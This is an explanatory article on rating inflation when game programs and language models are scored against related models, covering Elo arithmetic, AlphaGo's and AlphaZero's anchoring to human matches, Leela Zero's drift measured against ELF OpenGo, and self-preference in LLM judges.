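# Rating inflation when AI systems are scored against their own lineage

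## Ratings, anchors and what inflation means

Developers often measure an AI system's progress by playing a new version of a game program against older versions, or by having one language model grade another's answers, and then turning the results into a rating. Rating inflation is a gain in such a rating that exceeds the gain in strength people take it to show. The risk is greatest when the opponents or graders come from the system's own lineage, a set of models linked by descent or by shared training data, base model or developer. An internal rating uses only games or judgments within one lineage. External strength is performance against opponents, graders or correct answers from outside it.

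In 2018 one Go program's neural network gained 882 rating points on a public scale, although nobody had changed the network. Members of a Go forum puzzled over the figure in chut's thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* A player with an 882-point lead should score about 99.4%, so taken literally, the gain would mean that the network could beat an exact copy of itself in almost every game. The explanation for the gain depends on what the ratings measure.

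### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, an American physics professor and chess master, built his rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. It gives each player one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the expected score between them, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5. In the form now usual for game programs, which *AlphaDDA* (2021) uses among many others, a player rated D points above an opponent has the expected score

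E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Turned round, the formula converts a result into a rating difference:

D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

The fraction E / (1 − E) is the odds. A 90% score means odds of 9 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 9 is 0.954, and 400 times that is 382 points.

| Expected score | Odds | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 to 1 | 35 |
| 76% | 3.17 to 1 | 200 |
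| 90% | 9 to 1 | 382 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 798 |

Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, used the normal distribution instead, and in his table a 90% score corresponds to a rating difference of roughly 366 points. The two versions differ noticeably only for lopsided matches.

Chess federations adjust a rating after each event, adding a fixed multiple of the gap between the actual and the expected score. Researchers who have all the results can fit every rating at once, choosing the ratings that make the observed results most probable. Statisticians call this a Bradley–Terry model, and it uses the same expected-score curve.

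### The zero is a convention

Only the rating difference D appears in the formula, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes none of the predictions. Elo called this a floating scale because chess has no reproducible reference marks like the ice and steam points on a thermometer. He kept 2000 as the reference point because chess tradition already used it, and he wanted the numbers high enough that nobody's rating would go negative.

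Researchers who rate programs choose whichever zero point suits them. David Wu, who develops the open-source Go program KataGo, uses random play as the zero of KataGo's scale. Posting as lightvector on the same Go forum, in the thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, he described that choice as arbitrary. KataGo's best networks were then rated above 13,200. A high rating is not in itself an error, but comparing this one with the human chess record of 2,882 is meaningless.

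An anchor is a fixed reference whose value is known independently of the system under test, not just a zero point. Jones (2021) had a good one in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He trained programs for the board game Hex and gave zero to perfect play, which the existing program MoHex can produce on boards up to 9×9. A negative rating on his scale therefore measures how far a program falls short of perfect play. Where no perfect player exists, researchers use a less satisfactory reference. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates language-model agents in games, gives zero to the weakest model in a single round of testing. When new models join, it holds the average rating of the unchanged baseline models fixed so that the additions do not move the reference level.

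### Large gaps are sums of small ones

If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula implies that A beats C at 9 to 1. Odds multiply, so rating differences add, and two differences of 191 points make 382. This assumes transitivity, meaning that the odds between A and C can be predicted from the other two pairings.

The rating formula converts a gap of 1,150 points into odds of 750 to 1, but hardly anyone ever plays the games needed to measure such odds. Wu recommended reading the gap as a chain in which the top player wins 3 to 1 against players who win 3 to 1 against others, and so on for six steps, which multiply to 729 to 1. The odds at each step come from real games, but the combined odds are inferred. Wu advised readers of rating graphs to rely on differences between near neighbours, within about 300 points, and to treat anything larger as a sum of smaller differences.

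Measuring a large rating gap directly takes many games. In 9×9 Hex the gap between random and perfect play is about 2,000 points, which by the formula above means the random player wins roughly one game in 100,000. (Jones gives one in a million.) He estimated that measuring this properly would take far more than ten million games, and he had 2,800 saved versions to rate. His main ratings came from playing the versions against one another. As a check, he also played 64,000 games between each version and a single top program. Both methods showed steady progress, with curves of a similar shape, though the check's were noisier. In the check, a tenfold increase in training compute was worth 600 points, nearly a fifth more than the 510 in the main ratings.

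### Four faults that share a name

People use "inflation" for several different faults, which do not have the same cure.

Moving a rating scale's zero point changes every rating by the same amount, so the differences between ratings stay the same. Suppose, in Wu's example, that new games between old and weak KataGo networks showed that an early stretch of training added 2,000 points, not the 2,050 on the graph. Every later network's rating would drop by 50 points, but nobody would think the networks had become weaker. Another forum member recalled a complaint that top Go players had lower ratings than top chess players. Rémi Coulom, who started a rating site for Go professionals, replied that he had added 1,000 points to everyone's rating. A shift causes problems only when someone compares ratings from two scales, or from two dates on a scale that shifted in between.

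On a stretched scale, the rating differences themselves are too large. If ten successive versions of a program each score 64% against the one before, each step is worth 100 points and the internal rating rises by 1,000. If an outside opponent scored 50% against the original version and loses to the newest one 90% of the time, the external gain is only 382 points. This can happen even if every game is genuine. Bill Spight, a contributor to chut's thread, suggested one mechanism: versions trained on their own games improve at the strengths they share and keep common weaknesses, which only an outside opponent exploits. Playing more games within the lineage would measure the stretched gap more precisely but would not shrink it.

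Accumulated luck is different, because more games do remove it. Many projects use gating, which means promoting a new version only if it beats the current one by a set margin. A forum member calculated that if a candidate exactly as strong as the current network must score 55% over 400 games, it passes about once in 39 tries, and each pass raises the rating by some 35 points. Failed candidates don't change the rating, so bad luck never cancels good luck. Even candidates that are stronger tend to have had some good luck when they passed. *SAI* (2019), a project in 9×9 Go, cites the belief that rating each network only against its predecessor inflates the scale, particularly with gating. The SAI team instead played every network against several others of similar ability, in about 13,000 pairings among some 1,000 networks.

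Ratings can also put players in the wrong order, because a single list of numbers cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the same project, describes networks for 7×7 Go that each beat the previous best but still formed cycles of three or more.

Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which one player is clearly the best but Elo can still rank that player second. Suppose the first player scores 55% against each of the others, and the second scores 95% against the third. Over one game against each opponent, the first player averages 1.10 points and the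 second 1.40. The best-fitting ratings then put the second player about 77 points ahead of the first, which predicts a 61% score between them instead of the true 45%. Without the third player, the first player is rated 35 points ahead.

This dependence on who else takes part also appears in practice. In preliminary experiments for *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ratings of unchanged programs moved considerably when the researchers changed the set of opponents. They warn that redundant or biased entrants can distort ratings even when the anchor stays fixed. Anchoring one player's rating corrects a shifted zero but does not, by itself, correct the other three faults.

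### When a language model does the scoring

No rule determines which of two essays is better, the way the rules of Go determine who has won, so researchers who compare language models need a person or a model to decide. Often they use an LLM judge, a large language model asked to score or compare other models' answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes pairwise mode, in which the judge outputs A, B or a tie, from pointwise mode, in which it gives a single answer a score from 1 to 10. Pairwise verdicts can be entered directly into the Elo formula as if they were game results. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does this with verdicts from people or models. Its scale is set around 1500, and again only the differences between ratings are meaningful.

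For pointwise scores a simple model has three parts:

score = answer quality + judge leniency + a bonus if judge and author are related

Quality depends on the model that wrote the answer, leniency depends on the judge, and the bonus depends on the particular pairing of the two. Researchers call the bonus self-preference when a model judges its own answers, and family preference when it judges those of a related model.

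Differences in leniency alone can be large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade the same Portuguese-language student essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The most generous and the most severe judge differed by 219 points, although all twelve correlated about equally well with human scores. Moving from one version of a judge to the next shifted scores by up to 133 points. A developer who upgrades the judge between two tests may therefore see every model's score rise at once because the scale's zero point has moved.

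The bonus is harder to see. Suppose one developer made both model A and judge A, and judge N has no tie to either model. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Lead of model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Judge N | 6 | 5 | 1 |

A reader with only judge A's scores cannot tell why model A leads by 2. The lead could come entirely from better answers, entirely from a bonus, or from any mix of the two. Having judge A grade a thousand more answers would make the 8 and the 6 more precise, but it would not separate quality from bonus. Judge N has no relative to favour, so its scores show that the quality gap is 1 point, and the other point of model A's lead under judge A is the bonus. Model B's column shows that judge A is also 1 point more lenient than judge N.

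The scores still don't determine the models' absolute quality, because adding a point to both models' quality and subtracting one from both judges' leniency would leave the table unchanged. The calculation also requires the second judge to be unrelated to either model. If judge N came from model B's developer, the difference between the two leads would be the sum of two bonuses, and nobody could separate them without assuming something about their sizes.

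In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show that one judge's scores, taken alone, can mislead about its bias toward its own family. They had four model families judge one another's answers in pairs. Each verdict divided one point between two answers, so a lenient judge could not raise every score. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen 2.5 appeared strongly biased, at 0.160, and Yi 1.5 hardly at all, at −0.004. But Qwen was the strongest family in the test and Yi the weakest, so this comparison mixed bias with differences in answer quality. When they instead compared different judges on the same family's answers, both families came out at 0.076.

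With more judges and models, researchers can do the subtraction for a whole table. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models graded one another. The researchers subtracted the judge's average and the model's average from each score, added back the overall average, and treated the remainder as favouritism. This method underestimates favouritism because the bonus also raises the averages being subtracted. The error is small with eleven models, but in the small table above, a true bonus of 1 would leave a remainder of 0.25.

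*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, treats judges that are also contestants similarly. It takes the gap between a judge's score for itself and its scores for the others, then subtracts the same gap calculated from the other judges' scores. This removes the effects of the judge's strictness and of differences in quality, provided the other judges assess quality correctly. When one K-Bench judge ranked a sibling model second and both other judges ranked it fourth, the researchers could not tell whether this reflected family preference or a real disagreement about the work.

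All these methods use other models to define quality, so a taste shared by the whole panel would also count as quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an outside reference score, the average of three trained human raters' scores. Its regression gives each judge a slope as well as a level, because a judge may compress or stretch the range of scores. In the paper's illustration, the slope is 0.8 and the judge's own answers get a bonus of 0.25. If two answers both score 0.5 on the reference scale, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. If its own answers are worse, the bonus can raise their scores to match the other model's and so go unnoticed.

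Human scores are also noisy. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but most ratings fell in the same few categories. Agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. Any real difference in quality that the raters miss can be counted as part of the estimated bonus.

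## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: ratings tied to human matches

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, ran into rating inflation with AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Its researchers responded by adding games against two human professionals to the rating calculation.

The ratings below come from Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

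| Version | Result against humans | Counted in the ratings? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 8–2 against Fan Hui, 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 against leading professionals online, 2017 | No | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | – | 5,185 |

Master learned from human games before it trained on its own. Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

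### Fan Hui as the fixed point

The scale comes from *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). The paper reports an internal tournament among versions of AlphaGo and five older Go programs, with about five seconds of thinking time per move. All the ratings were fitted together using BayesElo. A Bayesian fit assumes that enormous rating gaps are unlikely, so even a player that never loses gets a finite rating. Both the 2016 paper and the 2017 paper print the expected-score formula with a natural exponential, which would give a player with a 200-point lead an expected score of only 62%. Elsewhere, the 2017 paper equates a 200-point lead with 75%, which agrees with the usual base-10 formula.

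The team set the level of the scale by fixing the rating of Fan Hui, the European champion, at his public value of 2,908. AlphaGo had won all five of its formal games against him and three of five faster informal ones. The team entered all ten results and ignored the differences in thinking time. A score of 80% corresponds to a 241-point lead, which would put AlphaGo at 3,149, compared with 3,140 from the fit.

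Without the two informal losses, the human games would have set no upper limit on AlphaGo's rating. Even with them, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate, based on 8 wins in 10 games, is wide. It runs from 44% to 97%, or from about 40 rating points below Fan Hui to 635 above him. The rating also applies only to AlphaGo running on many machines. On a single machine, the same program was rated 2,890.

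### Five games against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Soon afterwards David Silver, the project's lead researcher, gave a lecture in London and showed a rating chart with a printed warning that the ratings came from self-play. Members of a Go forum discussed a photograph of the chart in the thread *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!* and read AlphaGo Lee's rating as about 4,500. Lee Sedol's public rating was 3,518.

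One member, Uberdude, pointed out that even a program rated 4,000 should win about 95% of its games against Lee Sedol, and so win more than three-quarters of five-game matches 5–0. A single loss is therefore only weak evidence against a rating of 4,000. It is much stronger evidence against 4,500, because a program with that rating would lose at least one game in fewer than 2% of such matches. Uberdude also cautioned against reading too much into the loss, because it came from one move far below AlphaGo's usual standard, and a version with that flaw fixed might deserve a very high rating.

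A Go programmer posting as pasky wrote in the same thread that self-play always exaggerates a program's gains. He said a new version that wins 75% of its games against the old one may win only 52% against an unrelated program. If the old version scored 50% against that program, the gain is 191 points when measured by self-play but only 14 when measured against the unrelated program. He expected the effect to be smaller in very strong programs.

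Another member quoted a counterexample from AlphaGo developer Aja Huang. Adding a neural network to the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen had made each "80% stronger" or better, presumably meaning that the new version won at least 80% of its games against the old one. Both programs rose by one rank against people on the Go server KGS. The 2016 AlphaGo paper equates one KGS rank with roughly 230 rating points, and an 80% score is worth 241, so nearly all of the gain carried over to games against people. Huang still agreed that people should be cautious about self-play results.

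The AlphaGo Zero paper, published by DeepMind in October 2017, listed AlphaGo Lee's rating as 3,739, about 750 points below the forum's reading of the chart. Silver and colleagues had run a new tournament with five seconds per move, fixing AlphaGo Fan and three older programs at their published ratings. They also included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because otherwise AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

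The new figure is close to 3,759, the rating implied by the human match alone. A 4–1 result corresponds to a 241-point lead, and Lee Sedol was rated 3,518. Other changes to the tournament may explain part of the drop, since the paper's Methods don't give the number of tournament games or the rating assigned to Lee Sedol.

The match is useful as an anchor because Lee Sedol earned his rating against people who had nothing to do with AlphaGo, but five games is a small sample. AlphaGo Lee won four of them, which gives a 95% interval of 28% to 99.5% for its win rate, so it could have been anywhere from 160 points weaker than Lee Sedol to about 900 points stronger.

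### The gaps above AlphaGo Lee

Adding the human matches lowered AlphaGo Lee's rating, and the later versions' ratings would have fallen too. But the gaps between AlphaGo Lee and its successors depend on games within the lineage, so the human matches did not test the size of those gaps. The 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master implies that AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 630 against Master.

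DeepMind checked the gap between its two top-rated programs, Zero and Master, in a 100-game match with two hours of thinking time each. Zero won 89 to 11, which corresponds to a gap of 363 points. The rated gap of 327 points predicts 87 wins, and in a match of this length chance alone could put the measured gap anywhere from about 250 to 490 points. The two figures are therefore consistent, even though the ratings come from games played at five seconds per move.

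This agreement is still internal to the lineage. Master has the same network design, search and self-play training method as Zero, and differs mainly in that it started from human games and used hand-made input features. The two may therefore share weaknesses that a match between them would not reveal. The same limitation applies to the 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee by an earlier version of Zero that had trained for three days.

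AlphaGo Zero's learning curve also depends on games against related programs. The team calculated it from games between successive versions and games against older programs whose ratings were fixed at published values. Each new version had to pass a 55% win-rate test over 400 games before it could generate training data.

DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), showed the ratings as a bar chart and described Elo as a measure of relative skill, but did not repeat the warning about self-play bias.

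### Why sixty wins give only a lower bound

Master's 60 straight wins against professionals are the best external evidence about the later versions. But the Elo formula cannot turn them into a rating, because a 100% score means infinite odds and therefore an infinite rating difference. The wins can be used to work out which leads are plausible. If Master had the same lead over every opponent, and the games were independent, the chance of winning all 60 would be:

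| Master's lead | Expected score per game | Chance of 60–0 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.3% |
| 520 | 95.2% | 5% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 55% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 99.999% | 99.9% |

Master's record against the professionals is very hard to reconcile with a lead of 400 points, but it easily fits leads of 800, 1,200 or 2,000. More wins against the same opponents would raise the lower limit on the lead without setting an upper one. If the professionals averaged about Lee Sedol's 3,518, Master's rating should be at least 4,030 or so. The published 4,858 meets that condition, as would 4,300 or 6,000.

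The choice of games and method can change a rating greatly. Oza (2021), in *5-year retrospective of AI*, cited a Korean list that rated Master at 3,665, below AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, with Zero still at 5,185. Oza had not looked into the list's method and saw no reason for Master to rank below Lee. The list also conflicts with the match between Zero and Master, since a gap of 1,520 points would give Master about one win in 6,300 games, but it won 11 of 100.

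### The three-stone claim

In May 2017 Master played a match against Ke Jie, the top-ranked human player, in Wuzhen, China. During the event Silver said that Master was three handicap stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, as Okun (2017) reported in *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*. Go players measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player starts with on the board. Silver also said that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and that AlphaGo Fan could give four to the best earlier programs.

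If handicaps between programs carried over to people, Master should have been able to give three stones to a player as strong as AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. David Silver warned that they did not necessarily carry over, and later gave his reasons in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. DeepMind had not trained the networks specifically for handicap play, and because AlphaGo learned by self-play it was "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself". DeepMind had also played no handicap games against people, so it had no results to base a conversion on.

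Professional players suggested another explanation, based on AlphaGo's habit of playing slowly when ahead. AlphaGo's training rewards winning, whatever the margin, so the program gives up points if its estimated chance of winning stays high. A version that receives three stones starts far ahead and may give its opponent many chances to catch up. Okun compared this with the first game of the Wuzhen match, in which AlphaGo's lead over Ke Jie shrank to half a point. A human player might guard the early lead more carefully, so three stones might be worth more to a person than to AlphaGo.

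The published ratings also make the claim hard to interpret. AlphaGo Lee is three stones stronger than AlphaGo Fan, and Master is three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, but the rated gaps are 595 and 1,119 points. In *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, forum member pookpooi used the chart from Silver's talk to calculate about 366 points per stone for the second gap. He noted that Master would be rated only about 4,400 at the 230 points per stone used on KGS.

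pookpooi thought the larger figure might be right, because each stone may cost more rating points at a higher level of play. Master may also have been more than three stones stronger, since Silver reported only that it won at that handicap. But a stretched scale would produce the same pattern. The match against Lee Sedol limited the first gap, and no human result in the calculation limited the second. On the 2016 chart, before that match counted, AlphaGo Lee had stood roughly 1,350 points above AlphaGo Fan. Games against strong programs from outside the lineage could have helped to decide between these explanations, but Master had no outside program near its level to play.

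The advantage that handicap stones give depends on the rules. In the handicap games for the 2016 paper, White kept komi, the 7.5 points awarded for moving second. Four stones were therefore equal to three free moves, compared with three and a half under standard handicap rules.

### AlphaZero and its single baselines

AlphaZero applies AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). For each game, they rated successive versions in a tournament at one second per move, which included a baseline program whose rating was fixed at a public value. The baselines were Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Lee in Go.

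Stockfish and Elmo are outside AlphaZero's lineage. AlphaGo Lee is an earlier program in that lineage, and its link to human play is its five-game match with Lee Sedol.

AlphaZero's rating curves are best supported where it overtook the baseline, because there the two programs can be compared directly. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, Elmo in under two and AlphaGo Lee after eight. Far above or below the baseline, one side wins nearly every game, so the ratings depend mostly on games between AlphaZero's own versions, which can exaggerate rating differences. The AlphaGo Zero tournament had a better check at lower levels because it fixed the ratings of four programs at values from 431 to about 3,140.

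The team also played 100-game matches at one minute per move. In Go the opponent was the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

| AlphaZero's opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% | 100 |
| Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 402 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 70 |

The chess result understates AlphaZero's lead, which is the opposite of inflation. AlphaZero never lost to Stockfish, but it drew 72 games, so its implied lead is only 100 Elo points. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in high-level chess, so a 100-point lead there is hard to compare with one in Go.

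The ratings also depend on thinking time. Holding Stockfish at its public rating assumes it plays at that level with one second per move on the test machine. AlphaZero also gained more from extra time than Stockfish or Elmo did, so its lead at one second per move may differ from its lead at one minute.

Because AlphaZero had only one outside opponent, it is also unclear how much of its lead comes from general strength and how much from a style that works well against Stockfish. The researchers partly tested this by playing 100 games from each of twelve popular human openings, and AlphaZero outscored Stockfish in every one. This makes it less likely that the lead depended on a few favourable openings, but a weakness that Stockfish shows in many kinds of position would have helped AlphaZero in all twelve.

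## Leela Zero: one fixed opponent exposes the drift

Like AlphaZero in chess, the Go project Leela Zero had one strong outside opponent, but it played that opponent repeatedly over almost four months, while its own rating rose by about 1,500 points. The results can be used to calculate how fast the rating scale was drifting.

Leela Zero is an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, which the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started in 2017. Volunteers ran self-play games on their own computers, and the project used those games to train a series of networks.

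### How promotions built the rating

Each new network played about 400 games against the current best one and replaced it if it scored at least 55%, the same test that AlphaGo Zero had used. The project converted each successful network's score into rating points and added them to a running total, which started with random play at zero. A score of 55% added 35 points, and a failed candidate left the total unchanged.

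In practice the matches varied in length. According to Leela Zero's FAQ, the project used a sequential test, which checks the score as games come in and stops once it reaches 95% confidence. Eleven promotion matches from April and May 2018 lasted 412 to 437 games, and the winners scored 54.3% to 59.0%.

Leela Zero's rating eventually reached 15,000, while AlphaGo Zero's had stopped at about 5,000. The gap puzzled a player on a Go server's forum, who asked *How strong is leela zero actually?* The two ratings are not comparable because their scales have different zero points. Rating differences between Leela Zero's own networks should still have predicted their results, but those differences were far too large.

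### The same network, 882 points higher

ELF OpenGo is a reimplementation of AlphaZero by researchers at Facebook. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that an early version won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Leela Zero's software could run ELF networks, so the project played its own best networks against an early one, which contributors called ELF v0. After each match, the project re-rated ELF v0 by adding ELF v0's lead, as implied by the score, to the rating of its Leela Zero opponent.

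Uberdude, the forum member who had questioned AlphaGo Lee's rating, collected the results in chut's thread.

| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero network | Leela Zero's rating | ELF v0's score | ELF v0's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | about 130 | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 | 468 |
| 20 May | 141 | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 | 375 |
| 29 July | 157 | 11,806 | 72.5% | 11,974 | 168 |
| 30 July | 159 | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 | 236 |
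| 16 August | 166 | 12,065 | 74% | 12,247 | 182 |
| 25 August | 172 | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 | 146 |

From 4 May to 30 July, Leela Zero's rating rose by 1,114 points. ELF v0 had not changed, but its rating rose by 882 points over the same period, so Leela Zero closed the gap by only 232 points. If all of its rise had been real improvement, Leela Zero would have ended 646 points ahead of ELF v0, but it was still 236 behind. The scale therefore overstated Leela Zero's improvement by a factor of about 4.8 (1,114 / 232).

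Extending the calculation to 25 August gives almost the same result. By then Leela Zero had gained 1,506 points and ELF v0 had gained 1,184, so the gap between them had closed by 322 points. The ratio of Leela Zero's gain to the reduction in the gap is 4.7.

Uberdude also used the July ratio to predict when Leela Zero would catch up with its fixed opponent. At that rate, closing the remaining 236-point gap would take about 1,130 points on the project's own scale, so he expected the two to be equal when Leela Zero's rating reached 12,977. An earlier estimate from three matches had given 13,020. He was surprised that the estimates were so close, since extrapolation is often unreliable.

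The factor of five is rough because it depends on which matches start and end the count. Between networks 157 and 159, the project switched to a larger network design, and the first large networks did worse against ELF v0 than the last small one. Ending the count at network 157 lowers the ratio to 3.6. Network 136 played ELF v0 the day after the first match in the table and was 485 points behind it. Counting from network 136 to network 157 gives a ratio of 2.7.

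The 232-point improvement is also subject to chance. If each match against ELF v0 had about 400 games, the true improvement could be anywhere from about 150 to 310 points, which corresponds to ratios from 7.3 down to 3.6.

Other contributors made lower estimates. In a discussion that began with *Self Elo* (Borrmann, 2018), a mathematician posting as MathAndreas put Leela Zero's inflation at roughly a factor of three. He didn't show a calculation, but his estimate is consistent with Uberdude's match results.

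ELF v0 was not a fully independent opponent either, because Leela Zero trained partly on games played by ELF networks, as Wu (2020) points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Those games probably helped Leela Zero learn faster, and may have taught it to play well against ELF in particular. In that case the 232 points would overstate its progress against other opponents, and the true inflation would be higher. A forum member posting as jokkebk suggested an opposite effect, that Leela Zero might win fewer games as its style came to resemble ELF's, because a small advantage decides more games between players with the same style.

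### How lucky promotions add up

A candidate only as strong as the current network still has about a 2.6% chance of passing the gate, or about one in 39. Over 400 games it wins an average of 200, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10 wins, so the 220 wins it needs are two standard deviations above the average.

Failed candidates don't lower the rating, so a thousand candidates exactly as strong as the current network would produce about 26 promotions and raise the rating by about 900 points without any improvement in play.

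To illustrate the problem, a contributor posting as moha pointed out that the rating graph would still climb if a bug made every network play at random. Another contributor, Vargo, expected the climb to slow almost to a stop, but moha replied that it would continue in a straight line because each new candidate has the same chance of passing as the last. Moha added that passing by luck is easier when the test can stop early.

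Luck also exaggerates real improvements. moha guessed that most of the networks that passed the 55% gate had a true score of around 52%, which is worth 14 points. A candidate of that strength passes about one time in eight. When it does, it scores about 56% on average in the match, which adds 43 points to the rating, about three times the real gain.

Smaller improvements produce more inflation. From early May to the end of July, Leela Zero's rating rose by about 39 points per network, while the gap to ELF v0 closed by about 8 points per network. An 8-point gain corresponds to a true score of 51.2%, and by the same calculation, a candidate that good would add about 42 points to the rating when it passed the gate. Luck at the gate could therefore explain all the inflation that Uberdude measured, though this does not prove it was the only cause.

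In the discussion of Borrmann's post, Trevor G noted that most of Leela Zero's candidates seemed to fail, but did not know the actual pass rate. A test with a 5% chance of passing an equally strong network would promote about one candidate in 20 even if none were better. If the project promoted only about that many, passing a single match at 95% confidence would be weak evidence that the winner was stronger.

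The gate was meant to find better networks, and ez4u, in *LZ's progression*, thought it did this well, even though some stronger candidates must have failed through bad luck. He called the graph of the running total "just cute PR" and said that measuring real progress would require testing networks from different periods against one another.

### Luck or shared weaknesses

A rival explanation, suggested by Bill Spight, is that successive versions keep the same weaknesses. The gains would then be real in games between versions but help little against ELF v0. He proposed training Leela Zero against ELF for a while.

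Cycles among the versions could have a similar effect. Uberdude imagined three networks with different strengths. A is good at reading ladders (long zigzag chases across the board), B is good at races to capture, and C has the best judgement of the whole position. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a project that happened to promote each network after the one it beats could repeat the cycle forever while its rating climbed.

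New games can separate these causes, because each predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | New games between neighbouring versions | New games between the oldest and newest | Gain against outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck at the gate | Well below the original scores | Much smaller lead than the rating implies | About as large as the new lead |
| Cycles or trade-offs between skills | About the original scores | Much smaller lead than the rating implies | Depends on the opponent |
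| Shared weaknesses | About the original scores | About the lead the rating implies | Much smaller than that lead |

Vargo had already run part of this test in May 2018, in the thread *LZ's progression* (2018). He multiplied the odds from the eleven promotion matches and calculated that the newest network should score 93.24% against the one from 18 April, a lead of 456 points. In a new 100-game match, it scored 78%, a lead of 220 points. Allowing for chance, the true lead could be anywhere from about 140 to 300 points, still well below the predicted 456.

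Shared weaknesses cannot explain why about half of the rating gain disappeared, because both networks belonged to Leela Zero's lineage and neither could exploit a weakness they shared. The remaining explanations are luck, cycles or both. Playing about 1,000 new games between each of the eleven neighbouring pairs would help to separate them, since 11,000 games would measure the average score to within one percentage point. If the average fell from 56% to 52% or 53%, luck would be the main cause.

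Later matches within the lineage, several of them posted in Vargo's thread *LZ's progression*, showed an even larger shortfall. In August 2019 network 239 scored 53% over 400 games against network 230, a lead of 21 points after nine promotions. At the usual 35 points per promotion, the lead would have been 315 points. In a separate 400-game match, network 240 scored 58.25% against network 230, a lead of 58 points after ten promotions instead of the expected 350. According to another post, extensive tests showed a true gain of about 5 points per network since network 174.

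Multiplying the odds is itself an assumption, and a contributor posting as dfan showed that it can also understate the gap in strength. In his example, three players each pick a random whole number and the higher number wins. Alice picks from 1 to 100, Bob from 51 to 150 and Carol from 101 to 200. Bob beats Alice 87.5% of the time, odds of 7 to 1, and Carol beats Bob equally often. Multiplying the odds gives Carol 49 to 1 against Alice, or 98%, but Carol always beats her. Spight still expected the method to mostly exaggerate the gap in Go, because a player has many separate skills and a network can gain in some while losing in others.

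ELF's training run supports him. Unlike Leela Zero, it had no gate, so lucky promotions could not inflate its ratings. Tian and colleagues calculated self-play ratings twice, first by comparing networks saved 25,000 training steps apart and then by comparing networks 50,000 steps apart. The closer spacing gave higher ratings. If odds multiplied exactly, the spacing would make no difference, because the rating gains over two short intervals would add up to the gain over one long interval.

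Tian and colleagues describe self-play Elo as "inflated" for two reasons. A network's rating rises whenever it beats its immediate predecessor, even if it does badly against older networks. The number of comparisons also affects the rating, and they attribute this to the nonlinear Elo formula. The formula alone does not explain this effect, because it was designed so that consecutive rating differences add up. Some failure of transitivity, or noise in the results, must also contribute.

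They also rated the networks with Nash averaging, which finds a mixture of the networks that no single network can beat on average, then rates each network by how well it does against that mixture. A network that beats its predecessor but has lost an older skill can therefore drop in the ratings. Nash averaging showed a loss of strength between 300,000 and 400,000 training steps, which did not appear in the self-play Elo ratings.

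The mixture still contained only ELF's own networks. To measure progress against fixed opponents, the team played each network against the prototype that had beaten the professionals and against two weaker versions of it. The new networks matched the prototype after about a million training steps and scored 60% against it by the end. Because these opponents did not change, rating errors could not accumulate from one match to the next, but the same team had built the prototype using a similar training method.

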